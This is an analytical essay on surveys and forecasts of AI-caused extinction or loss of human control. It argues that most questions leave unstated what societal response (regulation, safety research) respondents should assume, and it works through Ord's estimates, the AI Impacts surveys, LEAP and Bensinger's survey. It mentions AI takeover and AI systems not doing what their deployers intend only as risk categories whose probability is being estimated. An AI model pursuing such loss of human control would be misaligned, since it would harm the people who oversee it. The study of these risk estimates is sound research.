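# How questions about AI catastrophe should state the societal response they assume

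## What does an AI risk estimate assume about how society will respond?

An AI risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe within a stated period, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers gather these estimates by elicitation, which means asking people to state their beliefs as probabilities or ranges. They have asked both AI scientists and forecasters with good records on world politics. Individual authors also publish their own estimates. Many people in the field call their estimate a "p(doom)".

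An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe depends on the technology and on how the person making the estimate expects society to respond. A societal response is any action that changes the chance of a catastrophe. Governments can regulate, companies can hold back a product, researchers can find better ways to control AI systems, and the public can press for any of these. Someone who expects a strong and useful response will give a lower estimate than someone who expects none, even if they agree about how dangerous the technology is. Yet many surveys don't tell respondents which response to assume.

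### Elicited probabilities, asteroids and AI

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% probability is reporting a belief that it is about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which three of the ten balls are red. If the forecaster has made many such estimates, other people can check whether about three in ten of the events given a 30% probability happened. An AI catastrophe would happen at most once, so nobody can check an estimate of it this way.

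*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), takes this as a reason for governments not to base policy on the estimates. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and someone with a trustworthy model of a system can deduce a risk from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the published AI estimates have neither basis and rest only on the forecasters' judgment. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* similarly argues that the chance of a bridge failing and a personal p(doom) are different types of probability. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, which defends numerical forecasts partly because they let others see who predicts AI progress accurately.

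The wording of the question matters whether a risk estimate is a considered judgment or closer to a guess. A reader of a considered judgment needs to know what the forecaster assumed, and a guess probably depends even more on whatever future the question brings to mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroids are the one case where forecasters can put a sound number on a risk of this size. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency to large impacts that nobody has seen. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the resulting chance that an asteroid of 10 kilometres or more hits the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 1.5 million. He says the chance for the next century is a hundredth of that or less, because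 astronomers believe they have found all four such objects in near-Earth orbits and none is on course to hit.

People's beliefs and votes don't alter the orbits of asteroids, so an astronomer can state the chance of impact by itself and leave the response to a separate calculation. That calculation covers whether we could deflect an incoming object or stockpile enough food to live through the aftermath. Even there, the room for action is small. Ord was surprised to learn that the deflection methods under discussion apply only to smaller asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one a kilometre across, and is about a thousand times harder to push.

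With AI, the hazard is harder to separate from society's response to it. People build the hazard, so an estimate that left out all human action would be zero. Companies that build AI systems also try to make them controllable as a normal part of making a product that customers will buy, so some of the response is already part of development. There may also be years of warning in which to do more. Ord expects that as the technology matures, there will be signs too clear to ignore, including near misses, and that these will alert people to the danger.

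In the interview, Ord gives only partial credit to the argument that the danger limits itself because nobody would switch on a machine that was certain to ruin them. Nuclear weapons could destroy both sides in a war, and some planners saw that as an advantage. He also expects the evidence about AI to stay uncertain, so estimates of the danger will differ, and the people with the lowest estimates will be the ones who go ahead. A forecast of AI catastrophe therefore includes forecasts of politics, competition between companies, and progress in safety research.

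### Three readings of a silent question

Consider the question "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" It contains no response condition, that is, no words that tell respondents which societal response to assume. It is a silent question, and a respondent can fill the silence in at least three ways:

- Nobody does anything new. Laws, safety budgets and research stay at the level they have on the day of the survey.
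- Current efforts continue on trend. If safety research has been growing, it goes on growing at about the same pace, and no government or company makes a sharp change of course.
- Whatever response is likely already counts. The respondent thinks of the different things that society might do, weights each by how likely it is, and reports the resulting average.

Someone who follows the last of these gives an all-things-considered figure, which is the probability of catastrophe with every possible response weighted by how likely it is. Someone who assumes that efforts stay at their current level, or that they follow the current trend, gives a no-new-intervention figure, which is the probability of catastrophe if nothing is done beyond a stated baseline. Those two assumptions set different baselines, and a question that doesn't mention the societal response specifies neither. The difference could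 be large in a fast-growing field, where ten more years of growth would lead to much more effort than a freeze.

Taken literally, the question can only mean the all-things-considered probability, because it asks how likely the event is without attaching any condition. But a careful respondent has reason to give a business-as-usual figure instead. Risk assessors often quote that figure because it shows what is at stake if nobody acts, and a respondent who thinks the survey is meant to inform policy may suppose that its sponsors want it.

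Question writers have a standard check for vagueness called the clarity test. A question passes if someone who knew every fact about the future could say whether the event it describes had happened. "AI causes a disaster" fails because two people with all the facts could still disagree about what counts as a disaster and how much of it AI caused. Ord's category of "unaligned artificial intelligence" is also somewhat vague. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, listed five things it might cover, including systems that pursue goals of their own, systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner, and systems that upset the nuclear balance as a side effect. He could not tell which of them Ord's estimate included.

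The extinction question above does much better on the clarity test, but it still doesn't state what societal response it assumes. An all-knowing observer could say in 2100 whether humanity had died out, but not which future a respondent had been imagining eighty years earlier. The test can identify vague events but not missing assumptions, so the question writer has to state the assumption and apply the test to it too. "Society takes the risk seriously" would fail. "By the end of 2030 a United States statute forbids anyone to train an AI system above a stated size without a licence" comes much closer to passing.

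### The arithmetic of two cases

The two figures are linked by the law of total probability. Let C be the catastrophe and R a response, defined so that it either happens or does not. Then:

P(C) = P(R) × P(C given R) + P(no R) × P(C given no R)

The all-things-considered chance of catastrophe is the risk with a response times the chance of a response, plus the risk without one times the chance that none comes. If the response R covers everything beyond the baseline, the risk without it, P(C given no R), is the no-new-intervention figure, at least as a conditional probability. That can differ from the probability of catastrophe if someone blocked the response from outside. If several responses are possible, the sum has one product for each.

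Suppose Ann and Ben are both asked for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the question doesn't state what societal response to assume. Both believe there is a 50% chance of a serious response, and that the risk is 20% without one and 4% with one. Ann takes the question to be about a world that does nothing new, so she reports 20%. Ben accounts for the chance of a response and reports 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%. An analyst may attribute the gap of eight percentage points to different views about the technology, even though Ann and Ben hold the same beliefs.

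People can also report the same number when they disagree about the risk. Carla is less worried than Ann and Ben. Like them, she puts the risk with a response at 4% and the chance of a response at 50%, but she puts the risk without a response at 12%. If she answers the way Ann does, she reports 12%, the same number as Ben. If she answers the way Ben does, she reports 8%.

The gap between the two figures depends mostly on how likely the response is. With Ann and Ben's risks and a 10% chance of a response, the all-things-considered figure is 18.4%, close enough to 20% that the reading hardly matters. With a 90% chance it falls to 5.6%, and the same person could honestly answer 20% or 5.6%, depending on how they read the question.

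This effect has a limit. Even if the response removed the danger completely, the all-things-considered figure could not fall below the no-new-intervention figure times the chance that no response comes. So if a response is 50% likely, two people with the same beliefs can differ by a factor of two at most. This bound helps check how much of the spread in published estimates could come from questions that don't state the response they assume. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which the 75th-percentile estimate of extinction risk among AI experts was at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among expert forecasters. Different readings of the question could produce that gap alone only if everyone involved thought a response at least 99% likely, so real disagreement about the technology must account for much of it.

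The choice of reading can matter even when it changes an estimate by less than the estimate's own uncertainty. Ord warns in the table of his book that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which is more than the gap between Ann and Ben. But errors of judgment may fall on either side and partly cancel when an analyst takes the median of many answers. When people expect the response to help, the choice of reading shifts their answers in one direction, so a larger sample does not remove the difference.

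A societal response can also increase the risk. According to Wiblin's notes on Ord's book, a treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's programme to develop them in the Second World War. The reasoning was that if the Western powers wanted to outlaw these weapons, they must be good to have. Similarly, if a respondent expects governments to react to the danger from AI by racing each other to build it, their all-things-considered estimate will be higher than their estimate assuming no response.

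### Ord's assumption in *The Precipice*

*The Precipice* (2020), Ord's book on threats to humanity's long-term future, puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6 and the part due to unaligned AI at 1 in 10. By existential catastrophe he means extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He explains that estimates of future risks often assume business as usual, with concern and resources staying where they are today. His own estimates are all-things-considered figures that allow for the substantial efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks.

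In the interview, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that 1 in 6 is "not a business as usual estimate", and that his best guess is about 1 in 3 if humanity carries on mostly ignoring the risks. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which we will probably take out before pulling the trigger. He said we could take out both if we really got our act together.

By the rule above, the risk can fall from one in three to one in six only if the chance of a response is at least 50%. It would fall that far with a 50% chance of a response that removed the danger, or with a certain response that halved it. Ord did not say which was nearer to his view, and "a good chance that we will rise to these challenges" fits a range of probabilities and effects.

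The one in three covers all the risks together, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so doubling his 1 in 10 for AI does not give his business-as-usual figure for AI. He based the 1 in 10 on a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, we lose control of our future. He did not go below 20% because the researchers working on the problem find it extremely difficult. He did not say how much he had already subtracted for laws, treaties and caution, so readers cannot tell how large a response the estimate includes.

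Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether business as usual meant extending present efforts into the future rather than doing nothing. Ord agreed and added that the idea is hard to define, which was why he preferred the other figure for his main estimate. He said that a best guess at the chance that something happens is "just what a probability normally means", but that it is much less clear what a guess means when it is conditional on certain trends holding.

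An all-things-considered figure already includes the response the forecaster expects, so a response should lower the estimate only if it is stronger or comes sooner than expected. The estimate may therefore stay the same even as society responds. By February 2024, when Ord reviewed his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, and 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration at the first international summit on the subject. Ord welcomed these steps, but he also saw a worsening race between the largest technology companies and no clear direction for the overall risk from AI.

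Forecasters can also expect too much of society's response. Ord had thought that a clear and present danger would unite people, but he reported in the same talk that unity during Covid lasted a few months before old divisions returned. He also said that spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Such evidence should raise an all-things-considered estimate for any risk where the forecaster was counting on a warning shot, but it is no reason to change an estimate that assumes no new intervention.

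Ord makes a related point about climate change. People have lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what they would have been. Separately, scientists have narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees to between 2.5 and 4. That also makes the extreme outcomes less likely, but only because we know more about the climate. Either change lowers a single all-things-considered estimate, so a reader cannot tell from the number alone which has happened.

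Ord took more care over his assumption than most, but it still tends to drop out when others repeat the figure. Wiblin's introduction to the interview gives "a 1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century" without mentioning the efforts Ord is counting on, and it also narrows his broader category to extinction. In the University of Oxford's alumni article *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE*, Ord himself gives humanity roughly a 1 in 6 chance of not surviving the coming century, and the passage goes straight to the comparison with a revolver without stating the assumption. A reader who takes 1 in 6 as the risk if we carry on as we are will think that risk is half what Ord believes it is.

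## What have surveys on AI catastrophe told respondents to assume?

Ord could explain in his book what he assumed in his 1 in 6 estimate, but survey respondents have only the question and its instructions. A question has an explicit response condition if it or its instructions specify what to assume about society's response, for example that policy stays as it is.

Some questions limit which societal responses respondents can assume without specifying one. For example, a question might tell respondents to assume that extremely capable AI will one day exist, perhaps only to keep disagreements about timing out of the answers. That assumption also rules out a permanent government ban on such systems, but respondents remain free to imagine any other law, treaty or safety measure. Several of the best-known surveys contain a partial response condition of this kind.

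### Assuming that science continues

Researchers have polled experts about an AI takeover since at least the early 1970s, when Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered his question on the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by machines, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount Michie's poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own from 2012 and 2013, in which 170 of the 549 people they wrote to replied. The people polled included attendees of conferences on the philosophy of AI or on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and some of the most cited authors in the field.

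Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For this question, they told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A respondent who feared a nuclear war could then give a date based only on their view of AI research.

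It is unclear whether the instruction also excludes a strong societal response. A worldwide moratorium on AI research would interrupt scientific activity, but a respondent who thought the moratorium wise might not call it a negative disruption. Two people who knew every fact about the moratorium could still disagree about whether the assumption held, so the instruction fails the clarity test. Sandberg and Bostrom used a narrower instruction in a 2011 conference poll, asking people to assume that no global catastrophe halted progress. A moratorium is not a global catastrophe, so their respondents had no reason to exclude one.

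For the outcome question, Müller and Bostrom's survey told respondents to assume only that HLMI "will at some point exist". The instruction about science applied only to the timeline question, because it began "for the purposes of this question". Respondents divided 100% among five descriptions of HLMI's long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The mean for the worst outcome was 18%. It was 24% among people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 8% among the most cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers.

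This is a partial response condition. Respondents should ignore the chance that humanity permanently refrains from building HLMI, but they aren't told what to assume about regulation, safety research or caution at AI companies. Someone might believe there is a 20% chance that humanity permanently refrains, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. If only HLMI could cause the catastrophe, this person's overall probability of catastrophe is 8%, but they should answer 10%.

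Few of Müller and Bostrom's respondents seem to have thought it at all likely that HLMI would never come. Only 28 of them (16.5%) ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely. But they were answering on the assumption that science would continue undisturbed, so their answers are little evidence of how likely they thought a ban was. All the questions were on a single web page, so some respondents may have kept this assumption in mind when they reached the outcome question. If so, they may have left wars, economic collapse and perhaps a moratorium out of their answers to it.

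### Timing and risk in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, she and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and the 2023 survey, which had 2,778.

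The survey defines HLMI more strictly, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It includes the same instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which again applies only to the timing of HLMI.

In the timing questions, Grace and colleagues separated what is technically possible from what people decide to do. They told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year "if they chose to", and to ignore whether it would. For HLMI, they added "Think feasibility, not adoption."

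Even so, the instructions may have affected the dates. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" only by 2116. The two milestones are so similar that a gap of almost 70 years is hard to explain. Grace and colleagues point out that the instruction about undisrupted science preceded only the HLMI question, and that the question on full automation followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Because the two questions differed in both ways, the survey can't show how much the instruction contributed to the gap.

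Grace and colleagues gave respondents no such guidance about human decisions in the questions on catastrophe. Their outcome question closely follows Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist, then divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the mean in 2023 was 9%. Zhang and colleagues offered similar options to 524 AI researchers in 2019 and got a median of 2%, according to Grace and colleagues.

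### Three wordings of the extinction question

In 2023 respondents also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. About half received a general wording, which asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment. About a quarter received a loss-of-control wording, which replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The rest received the general wording with "within the next 100 years" added. None of the three questions stated what societal response respondents should assume.

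AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, written by Grace, explains that randomly assigning respondents to versions lets the researchers check whether views hold up across them. Before running the survey, the researchers also had people take it while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. This could show which societal response people assume when a question doesn't mention one.

The median was 5% for the general and 100-year wordings and 10% for the loss-of-control wording. The means were 16.2% for the general wording, 14.4% for the 100-year wording and 19.4% for the loss-of-control wording.

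Taken literally, the loss-of-control result can't be right. Extinction from AI advances in general includes extinction through a failure to control AI, so the second can't be more likely. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the people who got the loss-of-control wording happened to be more worried. With standard deviations of 23 and 26 percentage points and groups of 1,321 and 661, chance would produce a difference in means this large less than once in a hundred surveys. In 2022, when the groups were much smaller, the medians were also 5% and 10%, and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%.

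The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. That share was 47% with the general wording and 51% with the loss-of-control wording. The difference of about three points between the means is a better guide to the size of the effect.

At least two explanations could account for the higher estimates for the more detailed question. Describing how a disaster would happen can make it easier to imagine and so seem more likely, even though the added detail can only lower its probability. Or some respondents may have taken "human inability to control" as given, and estimated how likely extinction is once people have lost control. That reading assumes that whatever society did to keep control has failed, so it would produce a higher number for the same beliefs. The survey results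 don't show which explanation is right. Either way, respondents did not treat the question as a precise description of an event and work out its probability, so they probably wouldn't all fill in a missing assumption about society in the same precise way.

The format of the answer mattered even more than the choice between the three wordings. Nearly everyone who answered an extinction question also answered the outcome question, where the mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%, against 16.2% for the general wording, though both medians were 5%. One would expect the outcome question to produce the higher mean, because it assumes that HLMI exists, which should raise the risk, and because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction or permanent disempowerment. But dividing 100% among five outcomes probably discourages people from giving very high figures to one of them. An experiment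 that adds a response condition should therefore keep the format of the answer fixed, or the effect of the format could hide the effect of the condition.

### Changes over time and copies of the question

Leaving the societal response unstated also makes trends hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%. Over the same period, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, prominent researchers signed open letters about AI risk, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers may have come to expect a stronger response, but then the mean for the general extinction wording should also have fallen, and it hardly moved, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The outcome question doesn't cover what respondents expect governments to do, so its results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

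AI Impacts fielded the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 respondents (94%) answered the question on extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. In 2023, 95% of respondents answered one of the question's three wordings, so the new figures probably pool all three. If so, the mean rose by only about one and a half points from the combined 2023 mean of 16.6%. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from wave to wave, so the 2024 question probably didn't tell respondents what societal response to assume either.

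In November 2026, Kauk reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the general wording had been sent unchanged to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

The models may agree so closely because they repeat figures from their training data, including published expert surveys. Kauk thinks this likely, and it is a simpler explanation than a shared assumption about society. Of the explanations that came with the answers, 18% referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. If the models are repeating the results of questions that didn't specify society's response, their 10% is no clearer about that response than the surveys were.

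Unlike the survey, Kauk's prompt followed the question with four possible causes of catastrophe, including malicious use, a race between developers and loss of control, and required a choice between them. It described no remedies, which may have steered the answers towards futures in which nobody prevents the disaster. Kauk has published the explanations, so another researcher could count how many mention regulation or safety research. That would be an easy test of what the models' answers take into account, though weak evidence about human respondents.

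### Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for its wide spread of estimates. Its participants included superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to a summary by Grace and colleagues, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 experts on existential risk in general. The summary mentions the event and the date but no assumption about how society would respond.

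The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of the AI experts'. Different assumptions about society's response could explain this gap if both groups held the same beliefs, but the AI experts assumed no response and the superforecasters allowed for one. Given the limit on how much two readings can change the answers from the same beliefs, the superforecasters would then have had to think an effective response at least 87% likely. That is possible, but it requires the two groups to have read the question in opposite ways, and disagreement about the technology is a more natural explanation for most of the gap.

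The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the main results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For the largest risk, forecasters estimated the chance that a catastrophe related to AI would, within five years, kill over a tenth of the people alive when it began. They answered for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

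| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median experts' figures. As the Institute describes them, both scenarios specify what AI can do but not how governments or companies react. The rapid scenario does rule out any response that keeps AI from reaching human level by 2030, so it partly limits the response respondents can assume. It still allows responses that make fast-moving AI safer or that come after 2030.

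Some forecasters' written reasons show that they did count on such a response. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as many as 10% of people, partly because some expected earlier disasters to lead to protective mandates. A forecaster who expects mandates has already lowered the estimate to allow for them, while one who doesn't expect or consider them has not. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the 10% estimate as the risk if AI advances rapidly and nobody responds.

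Wave 9 also included a question about a societal response. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Because this question was separate from the one about risk, the results don't show how much lower the forecasters thought the risk would be under such a restriction. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Institute did not count this as a restriction on first release, because the company had already released the models.

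Combining the estimates for the two scenarios into one overall estimate would require a probability for each scenario and an estimate for any pace of progress in between. In an earlier LEAP result, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI was closest to the rapid scenario, but this is a forecast of the panel's opinions, not the probability that the scenario will occur. The Institute reworded its report after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the report presented the figure as the scenario's probability.

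### The wordings compared

Michael and colleagues, whose 2022 results Grace and colleagues summarise, asked researchers in computational linguistics whether they agreed that an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible this century. The question didn't state what societal response to assume, but this probably matters less here because someone who expects a strong response can still find a catastrophe plausible. However, the answers can't be turned into a probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, is the only one in the table that specifies a scenario for society as a whole.

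| Survey and year of fieldwork | Respondents | Event | Horizon | Response condition | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 AI researchers and conference participants | "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | Long run | Partial: HLMI exists | Mean 18% |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | Long run | Partial: HLMI exists | Median 5% |
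| Grace and colleagues, 2023, outcome question | 2,704 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | Long run | Partial: HLMI exists | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, general wording | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, loss-of-control wording | 661 AI researchers | The same, through "human inability to control" AI | None | None | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
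| Grace and colleagues, 2023, 100-year wording | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | None | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Probably mixed | Probably none | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 computational linguists | Catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | None | 36% agree it is plausible |
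| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters, and experts in several fields | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None in the summary by Grace and colleagues | Median 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | AI experts | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Partial: slow or rapid AI progress | Median 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
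| Kauk, 2026 | 241 language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 10% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | 272 AI experts | For example, over a million deaths | 2025–2030 | Explicit: business as usual | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The headline results are not directly comparable because the surveys count different outcomes. A permanent loss of human control that killed no one would count in the 2023 extinction questions but not in the tournament or in LEAP. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count in LEAP but not in the tournament. The choice of respondents also matters. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which reports 44 people's answers to a 2021 survey, ranked those results about fourth highest among some fifteen existing estimates.

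Most of the assumptions these surveys state concern the technology. Respondents are told to assume that HLMI will exist, that AI advances slowly or rapidly, or, for timing questions, that science continues undisturbed. These conditions don't specify how much society does to make the technology safer, and few respondents are told what to assume about laws, spending on safety research, or whether companies hold back dangerous products. The stated conditions can also raise or lower the estimate. Assuming that HLMI will exist, or assuming LEAP's rapid scenario, excludes some of the futures in which society stops or delays the technology, so it tends to raise the estimate. LEAP's slow scenario excludes the futures in which AI advances rapidly, and the estimates for it are lower.

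Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence the course of AI. Taken literally, a question that does not state what societal response to assume requires them to forecast those factors and combine the forecast with their technical judgment in a single number. If the question clearly stated the response, they would not have to make that forecast. "Business as usual" is a start, but it does not specify whether present efforts stay at their current level or continue to grow, a point Koehler raised with Ord.

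## Do respondents assume the same response when the question does not state one?

Respondents probably don't all assume the same response, but the evidence is thin. A few respondents to AI risk questions have explained in writing that they left out a response that other people counted, or that they interpreted the same words about safety work differently. Most of the written explanations, though, come from people who had considered society's response and disagreed about whether it would happen or work. A clearer question would not resolve that disagreement.

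### Tests of wording

The strongest evidence would come from a split-ballot test, in which a random half of the sample answers a question that does not mention society's response and the other half answers the same question with a response stated. Nobody seems to have published such a test for AI risk. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different wordings of their extinction question, but none mentioned society's response.

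Some respondents may assume no particular response when the question doesn't state one. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also surveyed members of the public. A commenter on Rose Hadshar's summary of the tournament's AI forecasts reports that the public's median estimate was 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on how the organisers put the question. The commenter thought the cause was either the example probabilities or a request for odds instead of a percentage. An answer that can change by a factor of 750,000 for either reason probably doesn't rest on a definite picture of the future.

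A 2021 survey of 75 people who worked on AI risk came closer to varying the response condition. The researchers asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, both with no response condition and in an imagined world where people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism or rationality did no further work on AI safety or governance and nothing else important changed. These overlapping movements have supplied many of the people and much of the money for AI safety research. The median answer was 10% with no response condition and 25% for the imagined world, and the mean was 23% and 32% respectively.

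If everyone had read the question with no stated response as assuming that all the movements' work stops, the two sets of answers would have been about the same. So at least some respondents were probably counting on the movements' future work. But the same people answered both questions, and some may have raised their estimate only because imagining a world without that work seemed to call for a higher number. Governments and companies could also still act in that world, so the result doesn't show whether anyone was counting on regulation.

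Similarly, the tournament's organisers ran a later survey that asked participants to assume that AI able to substitute fully and cheaply for human labour had arrived by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who took part gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, compared with 0.225% in their tournament forecasts. AI experts gave 6%, compared with 2%. The definitions of extinction differed slightly, but the original forecasts had apparently allowed for the chance that such AI would come later or never. People who lowered their estimates for that reason probably also lowered them for the chance of a good societal response, though the organisers didn't ask about this.

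### The comments on Bensinger's survey

Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that researches how to make advanced AI safe. In May 2021 he invited about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk to take a short survey, and 44 of them (38%) replied. He invited MIRI's researchers, people who had recently left OpenAI, and people at OpenAI, DeepMind, research centres in Oxford and Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

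In both questions, he asked for the chance that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The research question was about this happening "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the intentions question was about it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer to the research question was 20% and the mean was about 30%. For the intentions question, the median was 30% and the mean was about 40%. Answers to each question ranged from about 2% to 98%.

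The research question is unusual because it mentions society's response, specifically the lack of one. In a note explaining what he meant by "enough", Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world in which civilisation made a huge effort on AI safety. In that world, for example, software copies of human brains might let ten thousand top researchers work together for 200 subjective years, well before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The note leaves open how much safety research humanity will do in the real world.

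Bensinger published the replies without names, and 26 of the 44 include a comment. By a generous count, twelve of the 26 respondents who commented state an assumption about safety work or about how the people who build AI will treat it. Six describe the world they used for comparison. Five, including one of those six, discuss whether developers would apply the research or care about the danger. The remaining two explain that technical research is only part of the work needed and that they left out the rest.

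Several of these assumptions contradict each other. Two respondents who both answered 30% to the intentions question interpreted the note's example of the ten thousand researchers in opposite ways. One reasoned that a civilisation willing to pause everything for such a project would also give up some competitiveness for safety, which would remove most of the danger, and answered 25% to the research question. The other answered 15%, imagining that the researchers would hand a blueprint to the people actually building AGI, who might not follow it. This respondent said the answer would have been about 30%, the same as for the intentions question, if the researchers had built the first AGI themselves.

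Respondents also disagreed about whether unused or badly applied safety research counts as a failure of research. One answered 68% to the research question and included cases where some people do enough research but others don't know about it, don't care or apply it badly. Another deliberately left such cases out, answering 10% to the research question and 12% to the intentions question. This respondent said the difference arose because the people building AGI might ignore the research even if it solved the technical problems.

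A MIRI employee who answered 50% to the research question did not assume the scenario in the note. This respondent was "not imagining an ideal civilizational effort", only a world in which alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was much better. Another respondent did assume the note's scenario, imagined an effort so large that it might also fix failures of coordination between people, and answered 10%.

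Three other respondents gave a second number for a different reading of the intentions question. Their answers would have dropped from 50% to about 15%, from 56% to 38%, and from 96% to 85%. These readings concerned what counted as a bad or unintended outcome, so unstated assumptions about society are only one of several sources of ambiguity, and perhaps not the largest.

None of the twelve commenters said how much safety research or regulation they expected in the real world. Their comments are direct evidence that people understand a description of society's response in different ways, but only indirect evidence about what people assume when a question contains no description, though it would be odd if respondents agreed more closely when given less information. The commenters were also more worried than average, with a median answer of about 57% to the intentions question.

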